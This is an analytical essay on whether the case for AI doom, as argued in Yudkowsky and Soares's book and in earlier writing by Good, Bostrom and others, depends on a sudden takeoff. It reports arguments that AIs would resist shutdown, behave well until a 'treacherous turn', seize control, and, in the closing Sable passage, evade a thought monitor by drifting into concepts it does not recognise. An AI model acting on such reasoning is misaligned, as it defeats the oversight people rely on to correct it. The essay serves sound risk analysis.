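# Does the case for AI doom depend on a sudden takeoff?

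## What do people mean by AI doom?

"AI doom" is an informal name for artificial intelligence killing humanity or permanently taking control from it. People also use the phrase for the prediction that this will happen. The organization best known for that prediction is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. In 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for it in a book for general readers whose title states its thesis, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

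Reviewers soon disagreed about whether the argument depends on a sudden takeoff. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of doom depends on AI passing rapidly and sharply from below human ability to above it, and that they barely defend this premise. Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), replied that the premise is "not load bearing". Yudkowsky and Soares also write, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of their book's online supplement, that takeoff speed "doesn't affect the outcome".

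Part of the disagreement was about terminology. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier agreed that she had picked the most extreme of several related terms. But she maintained the narrower claim that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first AI of human-like generality and the systems before it.

### The basic case

The argument has four steps.

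*Superhuman AI is possible.* The claim is that nothing prevents engineers from eventually building a superintelligence, an AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) bases this mostly on hardware. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could evolve to be. MIRI also cites the board game Go, where programs went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. This shows only that human level is not a natural stopping point in one narrow game.

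*Training shapes an AI's aims imperfectly.* An "aim" need not involve any feeling. The chess program Stockfish aims to win in the sense that it keeps steering toward a win whatever its opponent does. Alignment means getting an AI to have the aims its developers intend, including in situations outside its training. Developers cannot write those aims in directly. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025) explains that they arrange billions of numbers in a mathematical structure and let an optimization algorithm adjust them over trillions of words of text. Nobody can look at the finished numbers and see what behavior they encode.

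MIRI divides the difficulty into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right target. If the target omits something people care about, a capable system may damage it in pursuit of the target. Inner alignment is the problem of getting any chosen target into the system. Training acts on behavior, and systems with quite different aims can behave the same way during training and differently afterwards. MIRI compares this to human taste. Natural selection favored passing on genes, and it produced creatures that like sugar and fat, a preference that tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. Kraus finds the analogy loose because no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and change course.

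Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most goals give an agent reasons to seek resources and power and to avoid being shut down. MIRI's toy example is an AI whose aim is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, much as a wall is. If someone switches the AI off or changes its aim, the ball probably stays where it is, so the AI has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire influence and resources, which make success more likely. The same reasoning applies to almost any other long-term aim. It requires an AI that pursues distant outcomes persistently, but not malice or a survival instinct. MIRI expects companies to build such systems because long, difficult tasks require that persistence.

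*A superior agent would win.* Yudkowsky and Soares think that if a superintelligence had aims that conflicted with human survival or human control, people would lose to it as surely as "a cavalry regiment from 1825" would lose to a modern army. As Kraus summarizes their reasons, an AI could think far faster than a person, store more, copy itself in minutes and find strategies no human anticipates. Kraus himself is less sure that people would lose, because intelligence is not the same as power. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories might block a takeover, and so might cheap AI monitors that read everything a larger system writes.

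None of these steps, as stated, includes a claim about speed. Harms thinks this is because the steps do not depend on it, while Collier sees an implicit assumption about speed in another of the book's claims, that humanity gets only one attempt at the real problem.

### Two readings of the prediction

On the *scenario reading*, doom is a prediction that events will follow a specific, sudden course. In the standard version, which Collier summarizes from MIRI's older writings, an AI becomes good at AI research and improves itself. The improved system is even better at AI research, and the process repeats until a single agent is more capable than all humans combined. The most extreme form is nicknamed FOOM. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes still defends something close to this scenario, though he acknowledges that most safety researchers consider it somewhere between "extraordinarily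 unlikely" and "already falsified".

On the *difficulty reading*, doom follows from the difficulty of aligning very capable systems, however fast they improve. A sudden explosion is then one of several ways things could go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares endorse this reading in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people.

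The book offers some support for both readings. Three of its chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually invents self-replicating microscopic factories. Collier thinks fast takeoff plays a major role in that story. Harms points out that Sable cannot improve itself much until well after humanity has lost control, and says this was a deliberate choice to show that the book's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

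Someone can also hold both readings. Yudkowsky and Soares think rapid self-improvement is "decently likely" but deny that their conclusion needs it. Different evidence would count against each reading. Ten years of gradual, forecastable progress from human level upward would be evidence against the scenario, but it would weaken the difficulty reading only to the extent that researchers had used the time to get better at alignment. A dependable way of giving AIs chosen aims would immediately undercut the difficulty reading, and it would also remove the fatal ending from the scenario, even if the explosion still happened.

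### Four properties that "fast takeoff" runs together

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it. "Fast takeoff" should describe only the length of that period, but writers use it to mean more than that. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, lists it with "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as terms for the same event. Short duration, a discontinuity, AI improving AI, and a single dominant AI are separate properties, and any one of them could occur without the other three.

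A fast takeoff takes little calendar time, whether or not it includes a sudden jump. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a bacterial colony that doubles every hour. It takes a day or two to become visible and then only hours to cover the dish, with no jump in its growth.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the distinction using hyperbolic growth, in which growth speeds up so much that the curve heads for infinity at a fixed date, *T*. If capability at date *t* is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), then with ten years to go, the next doubling takes five years. The one after that takes two and a half years, then fifteen months, then seven and a half months, and all later doublings have to fit into the remaining seven and a half months. (No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail somewhere before *T*.) The curve is smooth throughout, but most of the doublings happen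 in its last few months.

In a hypothetical takeoff with only this property, human engineers at six rival companies add computing power in small increments. Each month's gain matches the forecast, no AI contributes to the research, and within eight months all six companies have systems far above human level.

A **discontinuity** is a jump well above what extrapolating past progress would predict. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. For example, computer chess ratings jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress. Human programmers wrote those chess engines, rival engines went on competing, and the climb from weak to superhuman play took decades.

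*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts guns with aircraft. Early guns were in some ways worse than crossbows. A long series of inventions improved them without a sudden jump, though progress sped up during the industrial revolution. Powered flight had few useful halfway stages and few people working on it, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. The essay also counts a sudden change in the *rate* of progress as a discontinuity. AI Impacts' measure might not detect such a change at first, because capability pulls away from the old trend only gradually.

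When AI does part of the work of making better AI, each advance can help with the next. This loop may cause accelerating progress, called an intelligence explosion, but it can also exist without causing one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the fact that AI already assists AI research and works out what else an explosion would require. Much depends on the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. If every round takes three months, a year holds four rounds, and capability at the end of the year is finite however much each round adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the rounds shrink rapidly toward zero length.

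The loop of AI improving AI can be stronger or weaker. In a comment under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill said his best guess was that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year. The loop could be weaker still. If AI makes researchers a tenth more productive while the remaining problems become a tenth harder, progress stays on its old trend, even as AI goes on improving AI for decades at several competing companies.

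AI Impacts notes that even a strong loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. A fast enough loop would still look much like one from outside. Rapid progress could also come from other sources. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can substitute for human researchers, even if AI never speeds up its own software development.

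**A single dominant AI.** An AI, or whoever controls it, has a decisive strategic advantage when it is far enough ahead of everyone else to take control of the world. Collier treats a single AI that no other system can counter as part of MIRI's picture. Harms sees no reason why several AIs could not take off roughly in parallel, and quotes Yudkowsky and Soares saying they could have told their story with thousands of superhuman AIs. Dominance could also arrive slowly, without a sudden jump or self-improvement. For example, the major governments could license one AI project and ban the rest, and human engineers could improve its system a little at a time for forty years, until it runs everything.

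These properties are probably correlated in practice. A feedback loop is the usual reason to expect a short takeoff, and a short takeoff gives rivals less time to catch the leader. AI Impacts suggests that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. This claim is plausible where competitors are free to copy one another.

Speed and discontinuity cause different problems. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a fast takeoff deprives society of time to respond and coordinate, while a discontinuous one can produce capabilities that existing safeguards can't handle. One hope for safety is to use each generation of AI to help align the next. This is more likely to work in a fast but continuous takeoff than in a discontinuous one, because successive generations are closer in ability.

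### The conditional claim and the forecast

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review* (2025), spells out its unstated conditions: everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence with methods close to today's and in circumstances much like today's. Mowshowitz would add "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees. *The title is reasonable*, a defense of the book, lists what this claim leaves open, including when superintelligence will come and whether some careful company will stop short of building it. It also quotes Yudkowsky and Soares on the tone they intended, which is that of a person who sees a friend lifting a vial of poison and shouts "Don't drink that! You'll die!" The friend can still put the vial down, and Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a worldwide halt makes sense only if humanity can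 still choose not to build superintelligence.

An unconditional forecast is that everyone will die. Yudkowsky has also come close to this. Kraus recalls a post from April 1, 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable" and announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. MIRI as an institution takes a position in between, forecasting extinction as the default outcome if governments do not intervene.

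Getting from the conditional to the forecast takes a further premise, that someone will in fact build superintelligence under those conditions. Write *B* for that event and *D* for doom. Then

P(*D*) = P(*B*) × P(*D* given *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(*D* given not *B*).

For example, a hypothetical person who gives *B* a one in three chance, and doom a 90 percent chance if *B* happens, would put the chance of doom by this route at 30 percent. That person agrees with most of the book's thesis but still expects humanity to survive.

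The speed of takeoff can also affect whether the condition about present understanding is met. If takeoff lasts for decades, and researchers learn in that time how to control the aims that training produces, whoever builds a superintelligence will not be working with anything like today's understanding. The book's central sentence does not cover that case, so *The title is reasonable* counts people who expect it as agreeing with the sentence. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much people will learn before someone builds a superintelligence, which depends at least partly on how much time there is to learn.

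## How much did the early arguments rely on a sudden takeoff?

In an argument for doom, a sudden takeoff could explain why an AI would have the wrong aims, why one AI would dominate, or why nobody could correct a mistake. The best-known writers before 2015 used it mostly to explain why one AI would dominate and, to a lesser extent, why a mistake couldn't be corrected. They had other reasons for expecting an AI to have the wrong aims.

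The worry about machines taking over is older than the idea that they would do it suddenly. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins a timeline of such worries with Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that people would find themselves "the inferior race", but only "in the course of ages". Alan Turing, however, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

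### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, described the intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outperforms any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* points out that people who quote this passage usually leave off Good's closing condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also tend to omit the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

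Good treated the explosion and the machines' aims as separate matters. In 1959 he wrote, in a passage Muehlhauser reproduces, that an explosion could lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In his argument, speed raises the stakes but gives no reason to expect the machines to have the wrong aim.

Nor did he use speed to explain why one machine would dominate. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to decide to connect themselves into one. (By "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed, with medicine making "giant strides every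 month".)

His 1970 account of why people could not simply switch the machine off describes a process that could take years. The machine could recommend who should operate it, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs and advising that they be paid well. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and later, if necessary, imprisoned. This would work because the machine is persuasive and people take its advice.

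### Hanson's objection to a local explosion

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. They debated the question again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It keeps its improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand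 computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had apparently not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

Hanson argued that a useful tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like that, a project that keeps its work secret loses access to most of the insights it needs.

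Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a competition pulls ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if each win makes the next one easier, and it shrinks if rivals can copy the leader. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry left much more room for followers, mainly because information had become harder to keep from spreading.

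Yudkowsky agreed with the listed factors, but he put most weight on cumulative advantage and on "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this was why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Later in the debate he argued that when an AI's improvements make it better at improving itself, progress should either peter out or explode. A slow takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely.

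All of this concerns whether one project could dominate. In the comments, Yudkowsky treated whether the dominant AI would be harmful as a separate question. Hanson had called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor severely dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe an AI's ultimate values and its behavior. An AI could be more powerful than every rival and still be friendly, provided it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted that the factors on Hanson's list help determine how much, and how soon, people need to worry about friendliness.

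### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the disagreement more precise. He asked what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds, which could then do the same.

He explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor can split an atom and release more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons each one leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The level had doubled 14 times by then, roughly a 16,000-fold increase.

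The increase was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. Fermi could control the reaction because he understood this in advance. Yudkowsky thought nobody had a comparable understanding of how minds improve. The example gives a reason to think that speed can prevent correction, but only when people lack a theory good enough to make up for having too little time to react.

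Yudkowsky described what AI would look like for different values of a metaphorical *k*:

- **Well below 1, a "fizzle".** Suppose that an amount of thinking *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the improvement is about 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting it gives log(1,006.908), or about 6.915, and the round after that adds less than a hundred-thousandth. The AI stops improving almost at once, and even millions of brilliant AIs achieve only a little more than one.
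- **Slightly above 1, a "combustion".** AI speeds up the world economy, perhaps until output doubles every month to every year, but no single AI contributes more than a small part. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Far above 1, with quick returns, an "explosion".** The first AI to get sustained returns rewrites its software or acquires much more hardware, and is soon far ahead of everyone.

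His evidence for the explosion came partly from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. Humans also could not use their discoveries to make their own brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI could.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky wrote that a "hard takeoff", his term for this kind of explosion, could be good or bad, depending strictly on the AI's goals.

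### Bostrom and decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the most detailed of the early statements, relied more on suddenness. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, devoted a chapter to the question "Is the default outcome doom?" The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) breaks his answer into three theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so nobody can assume that a superintelligence would be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that it would have reasons to acquire resources, including ones that people need to live. The first mover thesis is that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage and become a *singleton*, a single agency that can solve all major global coordination problems.

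Only the first mover thesis concerns pace. Even if a superintelligence took two centuries to develop, its intelligence would not guarantee good goals, and it would still have uses for resources.

In arguing for a first mover, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the length of a typical lead. In six technologies over which the superpowers had competed, including the atomic bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles, the leader was ahead by between one month and five years. In his terms, which AI Impacts summarizes, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He concluded that two projects were very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would go through a slow one together, and that a moderate takeoff could go either way.

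One of his examples shows that a decisive strategic advantage does not require a fast takeoff, even by his own definition. In it, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leading project has a six-month head start, so it finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

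The nine months cancel out of this calculation. If *c* is the time from human level to the crossover, *f* the time from there to superintelligence and *L* the lead, the leader finishes at *c* + *f* and the rival crosses over at *c* + *L*. The leader finishes first whenever *L* is greater than *f*, even if *c* is nine years, as long as the rival stays six months behind. So Bostrom's argument for dominance requires the final stretch to be shorter than the lead, which can happen at the end of a long takeoff. It also requires that rivals cannot catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work, which Hanson had given reasons to doubt.

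Bostrom also had to explain why testing wouldn't reveal a bad goal to developers. His answer was the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak to gain more freedom, then acts on its real goals once opposition is useless. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that a patient AI could keep this up for a very long time. It also objects that, if so, no amount of good behavior could rule out a later betrayal. That consequence is awkward, but it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

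According to the map of Bostrom's argument in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. This conclusion doesn't address how safe a world without an explosion would be.

### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's reply

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later succeeded Hanson as the leading gradualist. His 2018 post "Takeoff speeds" revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Christiano reasoned that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would already be transforming the economy and would be almost as useful in war. A superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world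 that earlier AIs had changed beyond recognition, and its owner would find it much harder to overpower everyone else.

He proposed a test that people on both sides could use. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes more than 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. A takeoff that is slow by this test could still be over within a decade.

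Past economic growth has mostly been slow by this standard. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only cases it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates for such distant times are rough, but much more is known about the industrial revolution, which counts as slow.

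Yudkowsky responded to the post line by line in September 2021, in a discussion that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later published. He expected takeoff to be fast by Christiano's test. He mainly expected that growth would stay at about 5 percent a year and then "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", rather than that growth would rise to thousands of percent.

Part of his reasoning was that bureaucracy would limit AI's effect on the economy. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time went to bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change anything. Even a good self-driving car needs someone's permission to use the roads. If this is right, AI could get steadily better for years with little effect on output. A takeoff could then fail Christiano's test for slowness even if the AIs' abilities never jumped, so the test is a poor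 measure of discontinuity.

Yudkowsky's main objection was to the step from "slightly worse AI" to "slightly smaller impact". A system can contain 95 percent of its successor's technology and have much less than 10 percent of its effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but they can't get even a tenth of the way to the moon. Similarly, an hour before a nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but far less powerful.

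Christiano had already argued that AI's usefulness should improve more smoothly than usefulness did between chimpanzees and people, because engineers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage, whereas evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful. Yudkowsky answered that this explains why AI might develop differently but doesn't show that it will. Evolution found a small design change that produced much wider abilities, he argued, so AI developers might find one too. I think this establishes that a jump is possible, but it gives little indication of how likely one is when thousands of people are looking for every intermediate product they can sell.

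Yudkowsky also sketched an AI that secretly improves itself on stolen computers, and complained that people tend to treat such sketches as the "lynchpin" of his worldview. He said he was only giving a counterexample to Christiano's inference. In the same reply, he imagined developers who see a warning sign, back off and try to align their system. He predicted that they would fail, and that somebody else would go ahead if they refused to. That prediction is about how hard alignment is and how competitors would behave, and it could be true in a slow takeoff.

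### Did a premise fail, or was it never needed?

By the end of the 2010s, many people who worried about AI no longer argued from a sudden takeoff. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) argued that *Superintelligence* had relied on a discontinuity to show that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that developers could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn was likely. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace had since argued, without assuming a discontinuity, that misaligned AIs throughout the economy could gradually push human values aside. Others were more concerned about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value. Adamczewski observed that these newer arguments were generally less detailed.

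Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, had a similar complaint. He said in an interview that the classic arguments often assume a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI has little effect on the world until, within perhaps a day or a month, a single system appears with roughly the abilities of a person (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). If progress were more gradual, he expected people to see small failures before catastrophic ones and to have some institutions ready, though he acknowledged that people have not handled climate change well even though it is gradual too. He found some of the newer arguments more plausible, but would not have wanted to move millions of dollars based on a few blog posts.

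*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) also separated two hypotheses that people tended to combine. The first is that human-level AI will emerge suddenly, and the second is that explosive progress will follow once it exists. Christiano mostly challenged the first, so someone can agree with him about the years before human-level AI and still expect very rapid progress afterwards.

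The older texts support the view that a sudden takeoff was never essential to the argument, as far as an AI's aims are concerned. Good's remark about giving machines the right aim is from 1959, Yudkowsky's correction of Hanson is from 2008, and his footnote about hard takeoff is from 2013. A critic could say that the sudden takeoff was a premise that failed, and that people who already believed the conclusion then looked for another way to reach it. But these three texts can't have been attempts to rescue the argument from criticisms that came later.

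The critic has the better case on dominance. A single AI's decisive strategic advantage depends on its lead over the next-best AI, while the gradual stories depend on the lead of AIs in general over people, so they needed a separate argument. That argument did not bring everyone to the same conclusion. Adamczewski found Christiano and Grace apparently agnostic about whether the gradual harms would count as an existential risk.

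The evidence on correcting mistakes is more mixed. Good's machine doesn't need a fast takeoff to gain control of its off switch, but Adamczewski is right that gradual progress gives people more chances to learn from failures. Readers who replied to his post doubted this would be enough. One pointed out that people might notice misalignment in an early system, find it hard to fix, and keep using the system because it was still useful. Another was fairly confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but could imagine decades of worsening accidents and political fights that still ended in catastrophe.

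Many of the later arguments came from people who had never relied on the earlier ones, so the shift was not just one group changing its mind. Yudkowsky did change his emphasis. By 2017 he regarded self-improvement as only one possible source of rapid "capability gain", partly because programs had become superhuman at Go so quickly without it. But in 2021 he still expected an abrupt end.

Some of the confidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book may be left over from their older work, in which AI arrives fairly suddenly and pursues goals that fit a single mathematical measure of value. The book uses a broader framework. For example, they argue that AIs would not keep their promises to people. This is easy to believe of a single AI that has just become more capable than everyone else, but less obvious if takeoff is slow and there are many AIs of similar strength, because each would need the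 others to trust it in future deals. They also dismiss plans to have AIs help with alignment, but those plans look much better if there are several years in which AIs are good enough to help but too weak to take over. Collier's objection to their near-certainty is strongest on points like these.

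## Which steps of the argument need a sudden jump?

Most of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be just as strong if AI took fifty years to get from human level to superintelligence. The exceptions are the claim that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence and Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of doom, which they base on that claim.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford summarized the book in eight points. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms, who works at MIRI, checked whether any of them relied on an intelligence explosion and judged that the first four don't depend on takeoff speed. The table below extends this check to all eight points and to the four properties that "fast takeoff" conflates.

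"No" means the point could be true without the property. "Helps" means the property would strengthen the point but isn't required, and "hurts" means it would weaken the point. "Disputed" means Collier, Harms or their readers disagree about whether the point requires the property.

| Wildeford's point | Short duration | Discontinuity | AI improving AI | A single AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence is possible and will come eventually | No | No | No | No |
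| 2. Nobody understands AI well enough to give it reliable human values | Helps | Helps | No | No |
| 3. Training for competence produces goals that don't match human values | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Nearly any AI will want power and control | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Humanity gets only one chance to get an AI's values right | Helps | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| 6. Superintelligence will therefore almost certainly cause extinction | Helps | Disputed | No | Disputed |
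| 7. The only rational response is an immediate worldwide halt | Helps | Helps | Disputed | Disputed |
| 8. At a minimum, governments should prepare to pause later | Hurts | Hurts | No | No |

Point 2 describes the present, so it supports a prediction only if understanding is still inadequate when somebody builds a superintelligence. Harms acknowledges that people might acquire the skill in time if progress is slow. A short takeoff is one reason to expect them to fail, but they could also fail because the problem is very hard or because companies put little effort into it.

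Point 3 may once have depended on AI improving AI. According to Collier, Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AIs would have alien values, although he then expected programmers to design them by hand. She says he reasoned that an AI's values would change abruptly while it improved itself. Harms remembers a different argument, that nobody knew how to write down the right values or a process that would arrive at them. The current version doesn't depend on self-improvement. It requires only that an AI face situations its training didn't cover, which could happen gradually over decades.

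Point 5 of Wildeford's list combines two claims, and Collier questions both. The first is that a misaligned superintelligence would win a conflict with people, which is the subject of the book's sixth chapter. The list has no separate point for this claim, but point 5 includes it by calling failure on the first try catastrophic. The second is that nobody could practice on the real problem beforehand.

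She also thinks the call for a halt depends on the danger being a single AI that other systems can't counter and that can improve its own code so much that its hardware hardly matters. Harms has never heard anyone seriously suggest that computing power would be irrelevant. If it were, the chip monitoring that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would achieve little.

A sudden takeoff would weaken only point 8. A plan to pause once there is more evidence works only if the evidence comes early enough.

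### The exchange between Collier and Harms

Collier's review originally made a stronger claim than it does now. In the version that Harms quotes, she called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" and was baffled that the book gave it only two sentences in the introduction. In the revised review, she makes the same complaint about fast takeoff instead. She also notes that Yudkowsky responded to the earlier version by denying that his arguments depend on fast takeoff, but she still thinks they do.

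Collier's reasoning concerns point 5. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to fail at alignment because they will have only one shot, and nobody solves a difficult technical problem without learning from mistakes. Collier thinks this assumes that people can't learn anything about a superintelligence from today's AIs because the two are too different. She thinks people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

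Harms answered that continuous progress doesn't have to be slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, extrapolates existing trends and still ends with AIs that improve themselves explosively and kill everyone. Collier had cited the same scenario as one where people get plenty of chances to catch dangerous AIs in the act. Harms agreed that people get chances to notice the danger, but the explosion becomes uncontrollable because they don't stop in time.

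Harms also thought that Collier was confusing how many tries people get with whether their earlier work is relevant. If astronomers discovered an asteroid so late that there was time for only one attempt to deflect it, everything engineers know about spacecraft would be relevant, but a miss would still kill everyone.

Harms then tried to state the best version of Collier's argument, in which people would practice on AIs of roughly human ability and learn enough from their failures to succeed when failure became fatal. Harms thought there was some truth in this and favored going slowly for that reason. But practice on easier problems doesn't give people a second attempt at the hard one or show that it will be easy.

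In the comments, Clara Collier withdrew her wording about an intelligence explosion but still thought the book's scenario needed "a pretty radical discontinuity". She thought the book had not adequately answered a strong argument that gradual progress might keep people safe, though she was not predicting that it would. She would have agreed with a book that said there was an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. But Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that every current plan must fail, and she thought their case was "maybe plausible" without a discontinuity but not certain.

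She also objected to Harms describing the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. That description assumes an ability that a misaligned superintelligence might lack. Whether an AI can take over depends on the world as well as on the AI, so no level of intelligence is enough by itself. For example, the biologists she had consulted doubted that an AI could do the kind of bioengineering in MIRI's stories without many slow experiments in the real world. She expected a wide range of ability in which AIs surpass human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and thought that what people did while AIs were in that range would matter a great deal.

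Harms conceded part of this, agreeing that the book does not establish that everyone will certainly die. Harms would be surprised if readers who started out less confident than Yudkowsky finished it as confident as he is. It may be easy to predict that a godlike AI with the wrong goals would crush people, but it is much harder to predict how good alignment research will be by the time anyone can build one.

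That concession makes speed matter again, because researchers will probably know more after thirty years than after three. Harms can consistently say that superintelligence is extremely dangerous at any speed, but to be nearly certain of disaster, he would have to forecast what people will learn first. One commenter defended the book's confidence by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares mean "obvious, unless we were to learn new surprising information" and don't claim a watertight proof. That is a fair reading, but it makes a long takeoff more important, because people would have more time to learn something surprising.

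### What happens to Sable overnight?

Much of the exchange was about Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover. Engineers at a company called Galvanic combine three advances in Sable. One lets it reason in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of mostly in English. Another, "parallel scaling", makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. One night the engineers run Sable on all their chips for sixteen hours to see whether it can solve some hard math problems.

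Galvanic has told Sable not to try improving itself, and a smaller AI watches for thoughts about doing so. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, explains in his *Book Review* how Sable gets past both. Self-improvement would help with the mathematics, so Sable's reasoning drifts toward the permitted thoughts closest to self-improvement, until it thinks in terms that the monitor doesn't recognize. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the monitor to an alarm that responds to thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts but would miss thoughts about electricity and air pressure.

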